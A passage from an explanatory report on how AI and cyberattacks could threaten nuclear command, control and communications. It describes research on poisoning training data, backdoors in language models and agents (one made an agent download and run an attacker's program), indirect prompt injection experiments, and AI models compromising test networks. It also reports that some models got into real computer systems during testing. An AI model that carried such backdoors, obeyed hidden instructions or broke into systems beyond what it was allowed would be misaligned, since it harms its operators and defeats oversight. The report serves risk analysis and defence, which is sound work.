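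This protection is weak in civil aviation. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that outsiders could intercept and imitate the text messages that pilots and controllers exchange, because authentication and encryption are limited. Someone could, for example, send a false message cancelling a flight's clearance. The report also found that the Federal Aviation Administration lacked a defined way to detect all kinds of radio interference in real time.

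Some engineers want to identify transmitters by tiny flaws in their hardware, a kind of radio fingerprint that neural networks can learn. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, tested this idea with ten commercial devices. With full knowledge of the neural network, they could make it attribute up to 98.9% of packets (short blocks of transmitted data) to a device of their choice. With almost no knowledge of it, they still made it misidentify 81.7%. They altered the signals digitally instead of transmitting the alterations by radio, so these are worst-case figures. Even so, such a fingerprint would be a poor substitute for a secret key. Congress seems to have had a similar risk in mind when it stated as policy in the 2025 defence act, quoted by Hays, that AI should not compromise "the validation of communication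 from command authorities".

Forgery remains possible if an attacker steals the keys, recruits someone who holds them, or takes over the equipment that uses them. Citing Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, Conant and colleagues briefly describe a past weakness in the American land-based missile force that could have let someone send phony orders through a backup antenna. They don't say whether such an order would have passed the crews' code checks, which matters because getting a false message to a crew is much easier than getting the crew to accept it.

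In the longer term, quantum computers could weaken some forms of encryption and authentication. Systems that use public keys face the greatest threat, while shared secret keys should be much more resistant if they are long enough. Guerrero recommended that NC3 adopt new methods designed to resist quantum attacks.

### Faked voices in a leadership conference

The codes protect the order, but the conference calls before it depend on people recognising and trusting one another. Someone who could imitate a general's voice might tell the president that radar had confirmed an attack, or that a warning was false. The president could then issue an authentic order based on false information.

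The idea of faking voices predates modern AI, since the Canopy Wing plans included simulated voices. Convincing fakes are now cheap to make and have been used against companies and senior officials. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong was reported to have transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of senior colleagues. Later that year Ben Cardin, the chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with an impostor who looked and sounded like Ukraine's former foreign minister, but ended it when the questions became suspicious. In 2025 the State Department warned that someone had used an AI imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact foreign ministers.

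All these impostors used ordinary commercial services. There is no well-known case of a faked participant in a nuclear command conference, though a government would have good reason to keep one secret. An outsider would first have to get onto a secure line, which uses encryption and equipment with its own keys. An insider, or an intruder who controlled one of the terminals, would find this easier. The risk would also rise if leaders used ordinary phones because the secure network had failed or they were travelling, so an attacker might combine jamming with impersonation.

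Low data rates could make a faked voice harder to notice. Military equipment can compress speech to 2,400 bits per second, the rate used in the worked example, but this removes much of the detail that makes a voice recognisable. A listener who expects a flat, slightly mechanical voice is less likely to notice that something is wrong, and detection software is also less likely to detect the fake.

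Automatic voice checks also have weaknesses. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) tested adversarial attacks on models that analyse voices. The attacks weakened when the researchers played the sound through the air, though those designed with full knowledge of the model weakened less. An intruder on a conference line would avoid this loss by feeding sound directly into a terminal.

A challenge that only the real person can answer, or a call back over a separate secure line, gives much better protection than listening carefully. Both take time, and a president may have only minutes. If participants began to suspect fakes on every call, they might also take longer to believe a genuine warning from a general.

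## Can the AI be corrupted through what it learns or reads?

Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in language models by adding a few hundred documents to their training data, and have misled AI tools with instructions hidden in an email. Models used around nuclear forces should be harder to attack in these ways, because their owners control the network and much of the data. But a military that builds on a commercial model inherits whatever that model learned before delivery, and a tool that summarises open sources has to read text that anyone can write.

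### Poisoning the training data

Data poisoning means placing false or crafted records in the data from which a model learns. The attacker must control some of those records, but doesn't need access to the finished model or the computers that run it. The crudest method is to mislabel examples. If enough recordings of missile launches carry the label "wildfire", a classifier will learn to miss launches. Developers would notice the extra mistakes if they tested the model on clean recordings, but might not if the test recordings came from the same corrupted collection.

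Poisoning can also bias a model without making it noticeably worse at its job. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether an attacker could do this by posting comments on websites. Developers train language models on text copied from huge numbers of web pages, and some of those pages let strangers post. The researchers estimated the chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a random page would put it in a training set:

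0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, the text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove unsuitable pages. At those rates, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data, which automated posting makes feasible. The researchers simulated the posting, so bot defences on real websites could make a real attack harder.

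They also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, their largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test cases, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Further training on clean examples of how an assistant should respond removed most of the bias. The poisoned model then preferred the favoured company in 54.0% of cases and the clean one in 51.3%.

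### A backdoor from 250 documents

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a chosen trigger is present. To plant one, an attacker must control the training process or part of the training data. As with the corrupted signal classifiers, ordinary tests can miss the backdoor.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The models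 usually received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models were trained on more text.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was clearly degraded.

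With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so their number mattered far more than their share of the text.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. In that test, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

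Gibberish is a simple behaviour that anyone reading the output would notice. The team did not test whether its backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model.

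### Backdoors that survive later training

*SilentCall* (2026) recounts that by 2024 Hubinger and colleagues had built models with harmful behaviour that persisted through safety training. Cues such as the stated year triggered this behaviour. However, the researchers had deliberately trained it into the models, which a stranger posting on the web could not do.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned web text could plant a backdoor in an agent, a model that can run commands on a computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents. When a trigger appeared, the backdoor made the agent issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's website. One trigger was any file path containing a particular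 company's name. Such paths could occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would not have to deliver the trigger.

The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every task that contained the trigger. The largest agent issued the command at least once in 92.7% of tasks, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized one and 13.1% for the smallest. These figures overstate how often the backdoor works on a single try. A backdoor that worked 8% of the time would succeed at least once in 32 independent tries about 93% of the time. General benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on them before they became agents, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

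A different trigger, an unusual string of characters hidden in a document, worked in only 10.5% of tasks. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents instead of about 500,000, it worked in 1.4% of tasks. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents therefore does not apply to every kind of backdoor.

The style of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, as a technical note might, produced the 92.7% result, while those that imitated a conversation with an assistant produced only 3.2%. This may partly explain why the bias in Graf and colleagues' experiment mostly faded, since their planted comments were questions and answers.

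A supplier, or someone who tampers with a model before it reaches the buyer, can plant a backdoor more directly. *SilentCall* describes an agent that someone could fine-tune to send data to an outsider when the system date is in 2026, while still giving the user its usual reply. A buyer who tested it with a 2025 date would find nothing wrong. According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker can also tamper with the code that comes with a model, which a check of the parameters alone would miss.

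### Searching for a hidden trigger

Screening can find some backdoors. Microsoft (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner works mainly on fixed triggers and might miss one that depends on context, such as a certain kind of military crisis.

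Another method searches a model's parameters for the trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. However, an attacker who knew the method could train a model to evade it. In eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in some of the places the method examined, but not overall.

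A search can also give investigators a useful hint without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeated a hateful phrase when a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method found similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none set off the backdoor.

### Instructions hidden in a document

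Prompt injection requires no access to training. The attacker hides an instruction in material that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it. This works because the model receives both the user's request and the material as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to follow. The user may not see the damage, which occurs as soon as the model reads the material.

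*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. In one scenario, a marketing email told an assistant to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary, so the user received an ordinary-looking summary without its most important item.

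The participants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and averaged 4.82% in scenarios where the model used software tools such as email. An outsider should expect lower rates, because participants could see the conversation, knew which action to aim for and got immediate feedback. But one style of attack, which told the model it was in a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker might therefore practise on substitute models, as with adversarial examples.

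How much safeguards reduce the risk depends heavily on where the model works. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

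Newer models do much better. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios that tested it as a browser agent. In a more general test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result applies to Anthropic's own software, so a military contractor who put the model into a different program would have to test it again.

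### Three possible nuclear uses

Mishra and Reiner write that language tools "could be and often are" applied to diplomatic messages and intelligence reports in nuclear command, but name no such system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) also describes AI as already supporting intelligence analysis and decision-making around nuclear forces. Neither source gives enough technical detail to judge how exposed a particular tool is, so the cases below are hypothetical.

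An intelligence summariser that reads open sources would be the easiest of these tools to reach with prompt injection. An enemy could publish an article with a hidden instruction to leave out reports of troop movements. Unlike the competitors, the enemy would not know the summariser's instructions or see its output, and could not be sure that it would read the article. But publishing costs little, so the enemy could try many times.

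A fusion model that its owners regularly retrain on new sensor data could learn from events that an enemy has staged. Suppose the model raises an alert when the number of vehicles at a missile base is more than 1.5 times the previous month's. The base normally has 20 vehicles, so a jump to 31 would cause an alert. If the enemy instead increases the number by a quarter each month, to 25, 31, 39 and then 49, the model never raises an alert, even though the sensors have worked perfectly and nobody has broken into a computer.

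This method also works on people. Before the October 1973 war, Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal, which helped persuade Israeli analysts that the real build-up was another exercise. A limit that does not change with retraining would catch the extra vehicles in the example, but it would also cause alerts whenever the base was busy for a harmless reason.

The third case is a commercial base model that a military adapts for classified work. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls for closer partnerships with AI companies to bring their most advanced models into national security. It also lists stronger supply-chain attacks among the ways AI could threaten nuclear security. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning a commercial model on the military's own trusted documents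 would not reliably remove an existing backdoor. Their models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and there is no public evidence of a backdoor in a model used for nuclear work.

### What a closed network keeps out

Classified networks are separate from the public internet, in some cases by an air gap, with no physical connection to outside networks. This separation stops an outsider from sending messages directly to a model or testing attacks on it. It would also defeat the backdoor that Hu and colleagues built, because the agent could not reach the attacker's website to download the program. But a backdoor that changed an assessment from "exercise" to "attack" would not need an outside connection.

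Curated data are records that the owner has selected and checked. Curation keeps out text from strangers, but a trusted source can still pass on a false record in good faith. Curation also has to cover the supplier's original training data, which the buyer may never see.

| Problem | Does a closed network stop it? | Do curated training data stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web text in a commercial base model | No, because the model learned from it before delivery | Only if the supplier also curated its data |
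| A backdoor added by a supplier | No, though it can block actions that need an outside connection | No |
| Staged events in new sensor data | No, because the sensors record them | Only if the people checking the data recognise the deception |
| Hidden instructions in an imported article | No, though it limits where the model can send information | No, because the model reads the article after training |
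| A false claim in an imported article | No | No, for the same reason |

A closed network protects a model best when the model needs nothing from outside. An intelligence summariser needs imported news and reports to be useful, and base models, software updates and replacement parts also come from outside the network. An intruder who got inside the network could change the training records or the model directly.

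### How one planted report becomes two

A false report can mislead an AI summariser without a backdoor or a hidden instruction. Suppose an enemy plants a story on a minor news website claiming that a rival has moved nuclear warheads to a coastal base. The summariser processes it along with hundreds of other items and writes, "Warheads have moved to the coastal base." This sentence summarises the story accurately but omits the source of the claim.

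The next day, an allied intelligence service reports the same movement. Its analyst had read the same website and described the source only as "press reporting". A duty officer sees that the allied report agrees with the previous day's summary and concludes that a second source has confirmed the movement. If the summariser then reads the allied report, it may write that "multiple sources" report the movement, and the next reader will have even less reason to doubt it.

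Treating two reports as independent when one came from the other can greatly change an estimate. Suppose the officer starts with a 10% estimate that the warheads have moved, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a report like this is five times as likely to appear if they have moved as if they have not. One report multiplies the odds by five, to 5 to 9, or about 36%. Two independent reports multiply them by 25, to 25 to 9, or about 74%. Because the second report came from the first, the officer should have stayed at 36%, or returned close to 10% after learning that the website was unreliable.

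Intelligence officers use the term circular reporting when several reports seem to confirm a claim but all come from the same source. It happened long before language models. In 2001 and 2002, American agencies received three reports about an alleged Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger. The US Senate's intelligence committee later found that all three had come from the same foreign service, and the documents behind the story turned out to be forged. AI could make circular reporting more common by producing many more summaries and rewording each claim, so that copies of one story no longer look alike.

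The rule of independent confirmation applies to missile-warning sensors, not to written intelligence, so it would not catch the planted story. The story could not create a missile warning, but if an ambiguous warning arrived that week, officers who believed the warheads had moved would be more likely to take it for a real attack.

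## How could an intruder get in, and what has AI changed?

An intruder could get into a closed nuclear network through a supplier, a maintenance laptop, a removable drive or a person who already has access. No such intrusion into NC3 has been publicly confirmed, and the most frequently cited incidents involved neighbouring systems or equipment faults. During 2026, AI made it much cheaper to find weaknesses in computer networks and break in through them. There is far less evidence that AI can do this undetected, which an attack on NC3 would usually require.

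### Ways into a closed network

An intruder's earliest opportunity comes before the military receives its equipment. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, point out that manufacturers make many digital parts outside secure factories, so someone could add malicious software during production. Each later upgrade creates the same opportunity.

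An intruder at a supplier can also steal information that makes a later attack easier. Chatham House's 2020 study of NATO's command systems cites a US indictment of two members of APT10, a hacking group operating in China. Prosecutors said the group had stolen the personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel and broken into companies working on satellites, radar and computer processors. Such data could help an attacker choose whom to deceive and which equipment to study.

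Technicians plug laptops and test equipment into military systems to find faults and load new software, and they carry files between networks on removable drives. In 2008, a flash drive plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East introduced malicious software that spread through classified and unclassified American networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed this two years later. Chatham House describes a similar infection in 2011 at the ground stations from which pilots flew Predator and Reaper drones. The software reportedly logged every keystroke. The Air Force disputed this account, saying the software stole login details and was on a support network that did not control the aircraft.

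An insider may let malicious software in deliberately or by accident. The people who maintain computers often have wide access to them, even if their rank is low. Jack Teixeira, a junior technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, copied secret intelligence documents and posted them online in 2022 and 2023. He didn't alter anything, but an administrator with a different motive might have been able to alter data.

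The connections between old and new equipment are a less obvious weakness. Until 2019, one of the systems that pass orders to American nuclear forces stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force then replaced the disks with modern digital storage but kept the old computers. In a system like this, the new part has to behave like the one it replaced, and the old computer may be unable to check the data it receives because its designers assumed that any attached device could be trusted. Few engineers understand both generations of equipment well enough to test the connection.

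### What an air gap stops, and what Stuxnet showed

An air gap stops anyone who can reach a network only over the internet. It also hinders an intruder whose software is already inside. Lindsay argues that a sensitive cyber operation needs a channel back to its operators so that they can follow its progress and send new instructions. Without one, they have to plan for everything in advance.

An air gap does not stop software that someone carries across it. The computers that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz, the Iranian enrichment plant, had no internet connection. The Stuxnet malware probably reached them on a removable drive or a contractor's computer. Security researchers traced the early infections to five Iranian organisations. Stuxnet carried its own instructions and did damage only where it found equipment arranged as it was at Natanz. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed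 about 1,000 centrifuges.

The plant's operators took a long time to understand what was wrong. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, explained in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that one version of Stuxnet recorded normal sensor readings and replayed them while it interfered with the machines, so the plant appeared to be running properly. Staff at a warning centre would have the same problem if their screens showed nothing unusual during an attack, unless they could check against a sensor that the intruder had not reached.

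Stuxnet is weaker evidence that an attacker could disable a nuclear command network. Natanz used commercial controllers that the attackers could buy and practise on. The centrifuges ran for months, so the sabotage could work slowly and did not have to succeed on any particular day. An attack meant to block a launch order has to work within a few minutes, at a moment the attacker may not be able to choose. Stuxnet also spread beyond its makers' control to roughly 100,000 computers, mostly outside the plant, which led to its discovery.

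Isolation can also leave a network out of date, and so vulnerable even to malicious software that wasn't aimed at it. In January 2009, an ordinary computer worm called Conficker infected the internal network of France's nuclear-armed navy. According to Chatham House, the network had not received Microsoft's security updates. The worm disrupted logistics and communications, but the defence ministry denied reports that it had prevented aircraft from downloading their flight plans.

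### What the public reviews examined

The strongest public evidence of weakness comes from authorized attacks on American weapons, whose results GAO collected in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the systems in development that they tested. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. The testers often used simple tools, and the systems' operators often failed to notice the intrusions.

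Repairs were slow too. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found better testing and clearer guidance, but three of the five contracts it reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements when the military signed them.

GAO did not name the systems in its 2018 report, so outsiders cannot tell whether any had a nuclear role. An audit the same year by the Pentagon's inspector general was more relevant to NC3 because it covered missile defence. According to Chatham House's summary, some sites did not require a second proof of identity from users, some sent technical information without encrypting it, and some had no way to detect intruders on classified networks. The auditors worried that an enemy might learn how to get missiles past the defences, but they did not show that anyone could take control of an interceptor.

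In *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack by a sophisticated, well-resourced opponent. It also concluded that no technical approach could protect them completely. Most nuclear systems had never been assessed end to end against such an opponent, and the board called for an immediate assessment.

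Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer take this to mean that the government can no longer guarantee that nuclear weapons will always work as designed. It is reasonable to conclude that this assurance is missing, but the board had not found a way into the nuclear systems. Their own report drew on a group of former officials, military leaders and technical experts who met twice and worked through four scenarios. It concludes that technical security measures alone cannot provide enough confidence. It also states that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system, and treats an illicit launch order sent through a compromised command system as one of the less credible dangers.

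The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review described American NC3 as "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer reply that this can be true only when the assessment is made, because both the equipment and the attackers keep changing.

Unal and Lewis reached a similar view in their 2018 Chatham House report, *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, which relied on public information. They judged the likelihood of attempted attacks relatively high and growing, and noted that engineers had designed many nuclear systems before anyone thought much about hacking. The institute's later NATO study is more guarded, acknowledging that experts disagree about the size of the threat and that secrecy about the equipment makes it hard to design an attack that would work.

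These public reviews show that the Pentagon repeatedly bought weapons with basic security flaws and that officials were slow to fix them. None of the reviews reports a test of NC3. NC3 probably gets more careful protection than an ordinary weapon, but it has the same buyer and many of the same contractors.

### What the known incidents reached

The closest case to a forged launch order is a security flaw that nobody is known to have used. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that a Pentagon review in the 1990s found an electronic back door into the naval radio network that transmits launch orders to submarines. In his account, an outsider might have taken control of a transmitter on shore, such as the one at Cutler in Maine, and sent an order. The Navy then introduced new procedures for validating orders and retrained its crews. The public account depends heavily on Blair,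 but if he was right, the new procedures suggest that officials were not confident the old code checks would have stopped a false order.

The most frequently cited failure in the American missile force happened on 23 October 2010, when crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for nearly an hour. These made up about a ninth of the country's land-based force at the time. Reports cited by Chatham House attributed the failure to a circuit card that had come loose because of ordinary vibration and heat. Officials said the missiles could still have received orders through a backup. The fault shows how much can depend on a single part, and a real attack on a crew's communication links might look much the same to the crew at first.

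Hackers have twice broken into the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that builds and maintains nuclear warheads. In 2020, the NNSA was among thousands of organisations that installed a SolarWinds network software update in which Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code. The department said the code had reached only business networks. In July 2025, hackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents, to break into the NNSA and many other organisations. Microsoft linked the wider campaign to groups in China. The department said the attack had affected very few of its systems, and there was no sign that the hackers had taken classified information.

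The NNSA does not run warning sensors or transmit launch orders, so neither breach reached NC3. Both began with a flaw in widely sold software, and the 2020 intruders got in through a trusted supplier.

The 2022 attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, is the best example of a state cutting a communications network at the start of a war. About an hour before Russian troops entered Ukraine on 24 February, attackers got into the part of Viasat's European network that manages customers' modems and disabled tens of thousands of them. Western governments attributed the attack to Russia. The satellite kept working. Ukraine's armed forces used the service, though it is unclear how much they depended on it. The attack also cut remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

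Viasat's commercial network had much weaker protection than the links that carry American nuclear orders. The timing of the attack is still important, because Russia evidently had an intrusion ready when it needed one. Stuxnet sabotaged its target slowly, so it could not show that an attacker can do this.

### How well AI could break into networks by December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. No human helped any of the models. Because GPT-6.2 Astra had only 12 runs, its true success rate could be as low as about 78%.

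Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the median cost of a successful run was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and had not planted a route for the models to find. Both models formed and tested their own theories about the network and built tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier exercises.

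Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started with roughly the access of an attacker who had already broken in, but without login details. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search.

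AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said officials had not expected a model to solve the network until 2027. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had only in April become the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network with a planted route.

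Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets, a limit that AISI's test did not find. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, recorded average success rates of 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On exercises in evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular's and AISI's results are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than Zero Energy, but there is no common scale for comparing them.

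The rapid progress was already visible in the spring. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a software flaw from building an exploit that uses it. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and found Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The uncertainty was large, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

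Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given selected organisations early access to the model so that they could secure their own software. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But the project included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the increase may have come from more searching rather than a better model. In curl, a widely used program that people and other AI tools had already examined closely, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

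### From tests to real attacks

Evidence of criminals and states using these abilities emerged later in the year. On 3 November, British officials said they had not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of newly discovered flaws. But three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software that lets AI agents carry out many steps of an intrusion, often with cheap models that anyone can download. The NCSC said these tools were fast, thorough and inexpensive to run, but exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect. It warned that later versions might be stealthier.

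On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against governments, police and other critical sectors around the world. The bureau uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, under a presidential order. Skinner notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) that the FBI did not name the agencies attacked or the people responsible. Skinner also reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal civilian agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

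None of these warnings mentions an intrusion into NC3. The FBI's advice focuses on systems exposed to the internet, such as supplier portals and cloud services. A nuclear command network should not be exposed in this way, but the companies that build and maintain its equipment are.

### What defenders have gained

The same abilities help the owner of a system find its flaws before an attacker does. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, said that advanced models had taken under three weeks to do the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers. Epoch AI said the model raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws were serious, so engineers wasted less time.

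Repairs have sped up as well. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says in Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which the British government used advanced models to search its own public code. AISI used models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own cloud systems and found some. The methods that took more human effort gave the most useful results.

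Defenders also have to use AI more cautiously than attackers do. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker's agent can fail many times with little consequence, but a defensive agent that wrongly shut down a working link could have the same effect as an attack. In NC3, that mistake would violate the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

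Unlike most companies, the owners of a nuclear network can give an AI tool the designs and software, let it search an isolated copy for as long as they like, and keep the results secret. A foreign attacker has to steal or guess much of that information. But finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it, and changes to nuclear equipment need testing and certification. One programme had fixed only one of its 20 known vulnerabilities. If AI adds hundreds of flaws to such a list, progress will be limited by how quickly crews can repair them.

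### Is covert access to NC3 still very hard?

Lindsay wrote in 2019 that the difficulty of gaining remote access to NC3 and covert control over it "cannot be overstated". An attacker would have to carry out the reconnaissance and rehearsal he describes and also deal with the backups. The NATO study by Chatham House adds that if the owner changed the system's configuration, the attacker might have to rework the program.

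AI has made it much cheaper to find weak points and write exploits, which used to require scarce specialists. At $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts on a network like Zero Energy. But money was never the main obstacle for a large intelligence service, which lacks a copy of the target to practise on and a way to learn how the real operators would react. A model cannot work out the layout of a secret network it has never seen, or cross an air gap from a distant server.

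The evidence is weakest on secrecy, which matters most to Lindsay's argument. An intruder who wants to disable a launch order in wartime may have to stay hidden for years. In AISI's tests, the models faced no human defenders. Irregular found almost no improvement in evading detection between two successive OpenAI models, and the NCSC describes the attacks it has seen as noisy. On this evidence, Lindsay's conclusion still holds for the core of NC3, but progress since April has been so fast that it may not hold for long.

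His argument is less reassuring about the surrounding networks, because contractors, business systems and commercial communications have much more contact with the internet. The 2020, 2022 and 2025 attacks all succeeded there without the AI tools of 2026. With those tools, a less skilled group can attempt more of the work of such an attack, and a state can attempt attacks on many suppliers at once.

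More intrusions around military networks would also make officials more likely to discover one during a crisis and blame the wrong country, as they did in 1998. Some intrusions may be unintended. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, while companies were testing their hacking skills, some models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real computer systems. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

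## Would people catch a manipulated warning before acting on it?

In the four best-known false missile warnings, people recognised the mistake before anyone launched a weapon, usually within about ten minutes. In most cases they had a source of information that the fault had not affected. An attacker could try to falsify that source too. Even without an attack, an AI system that merges all the sensor data into one assessment could hide that source from the people on duty.

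### Four false warnings

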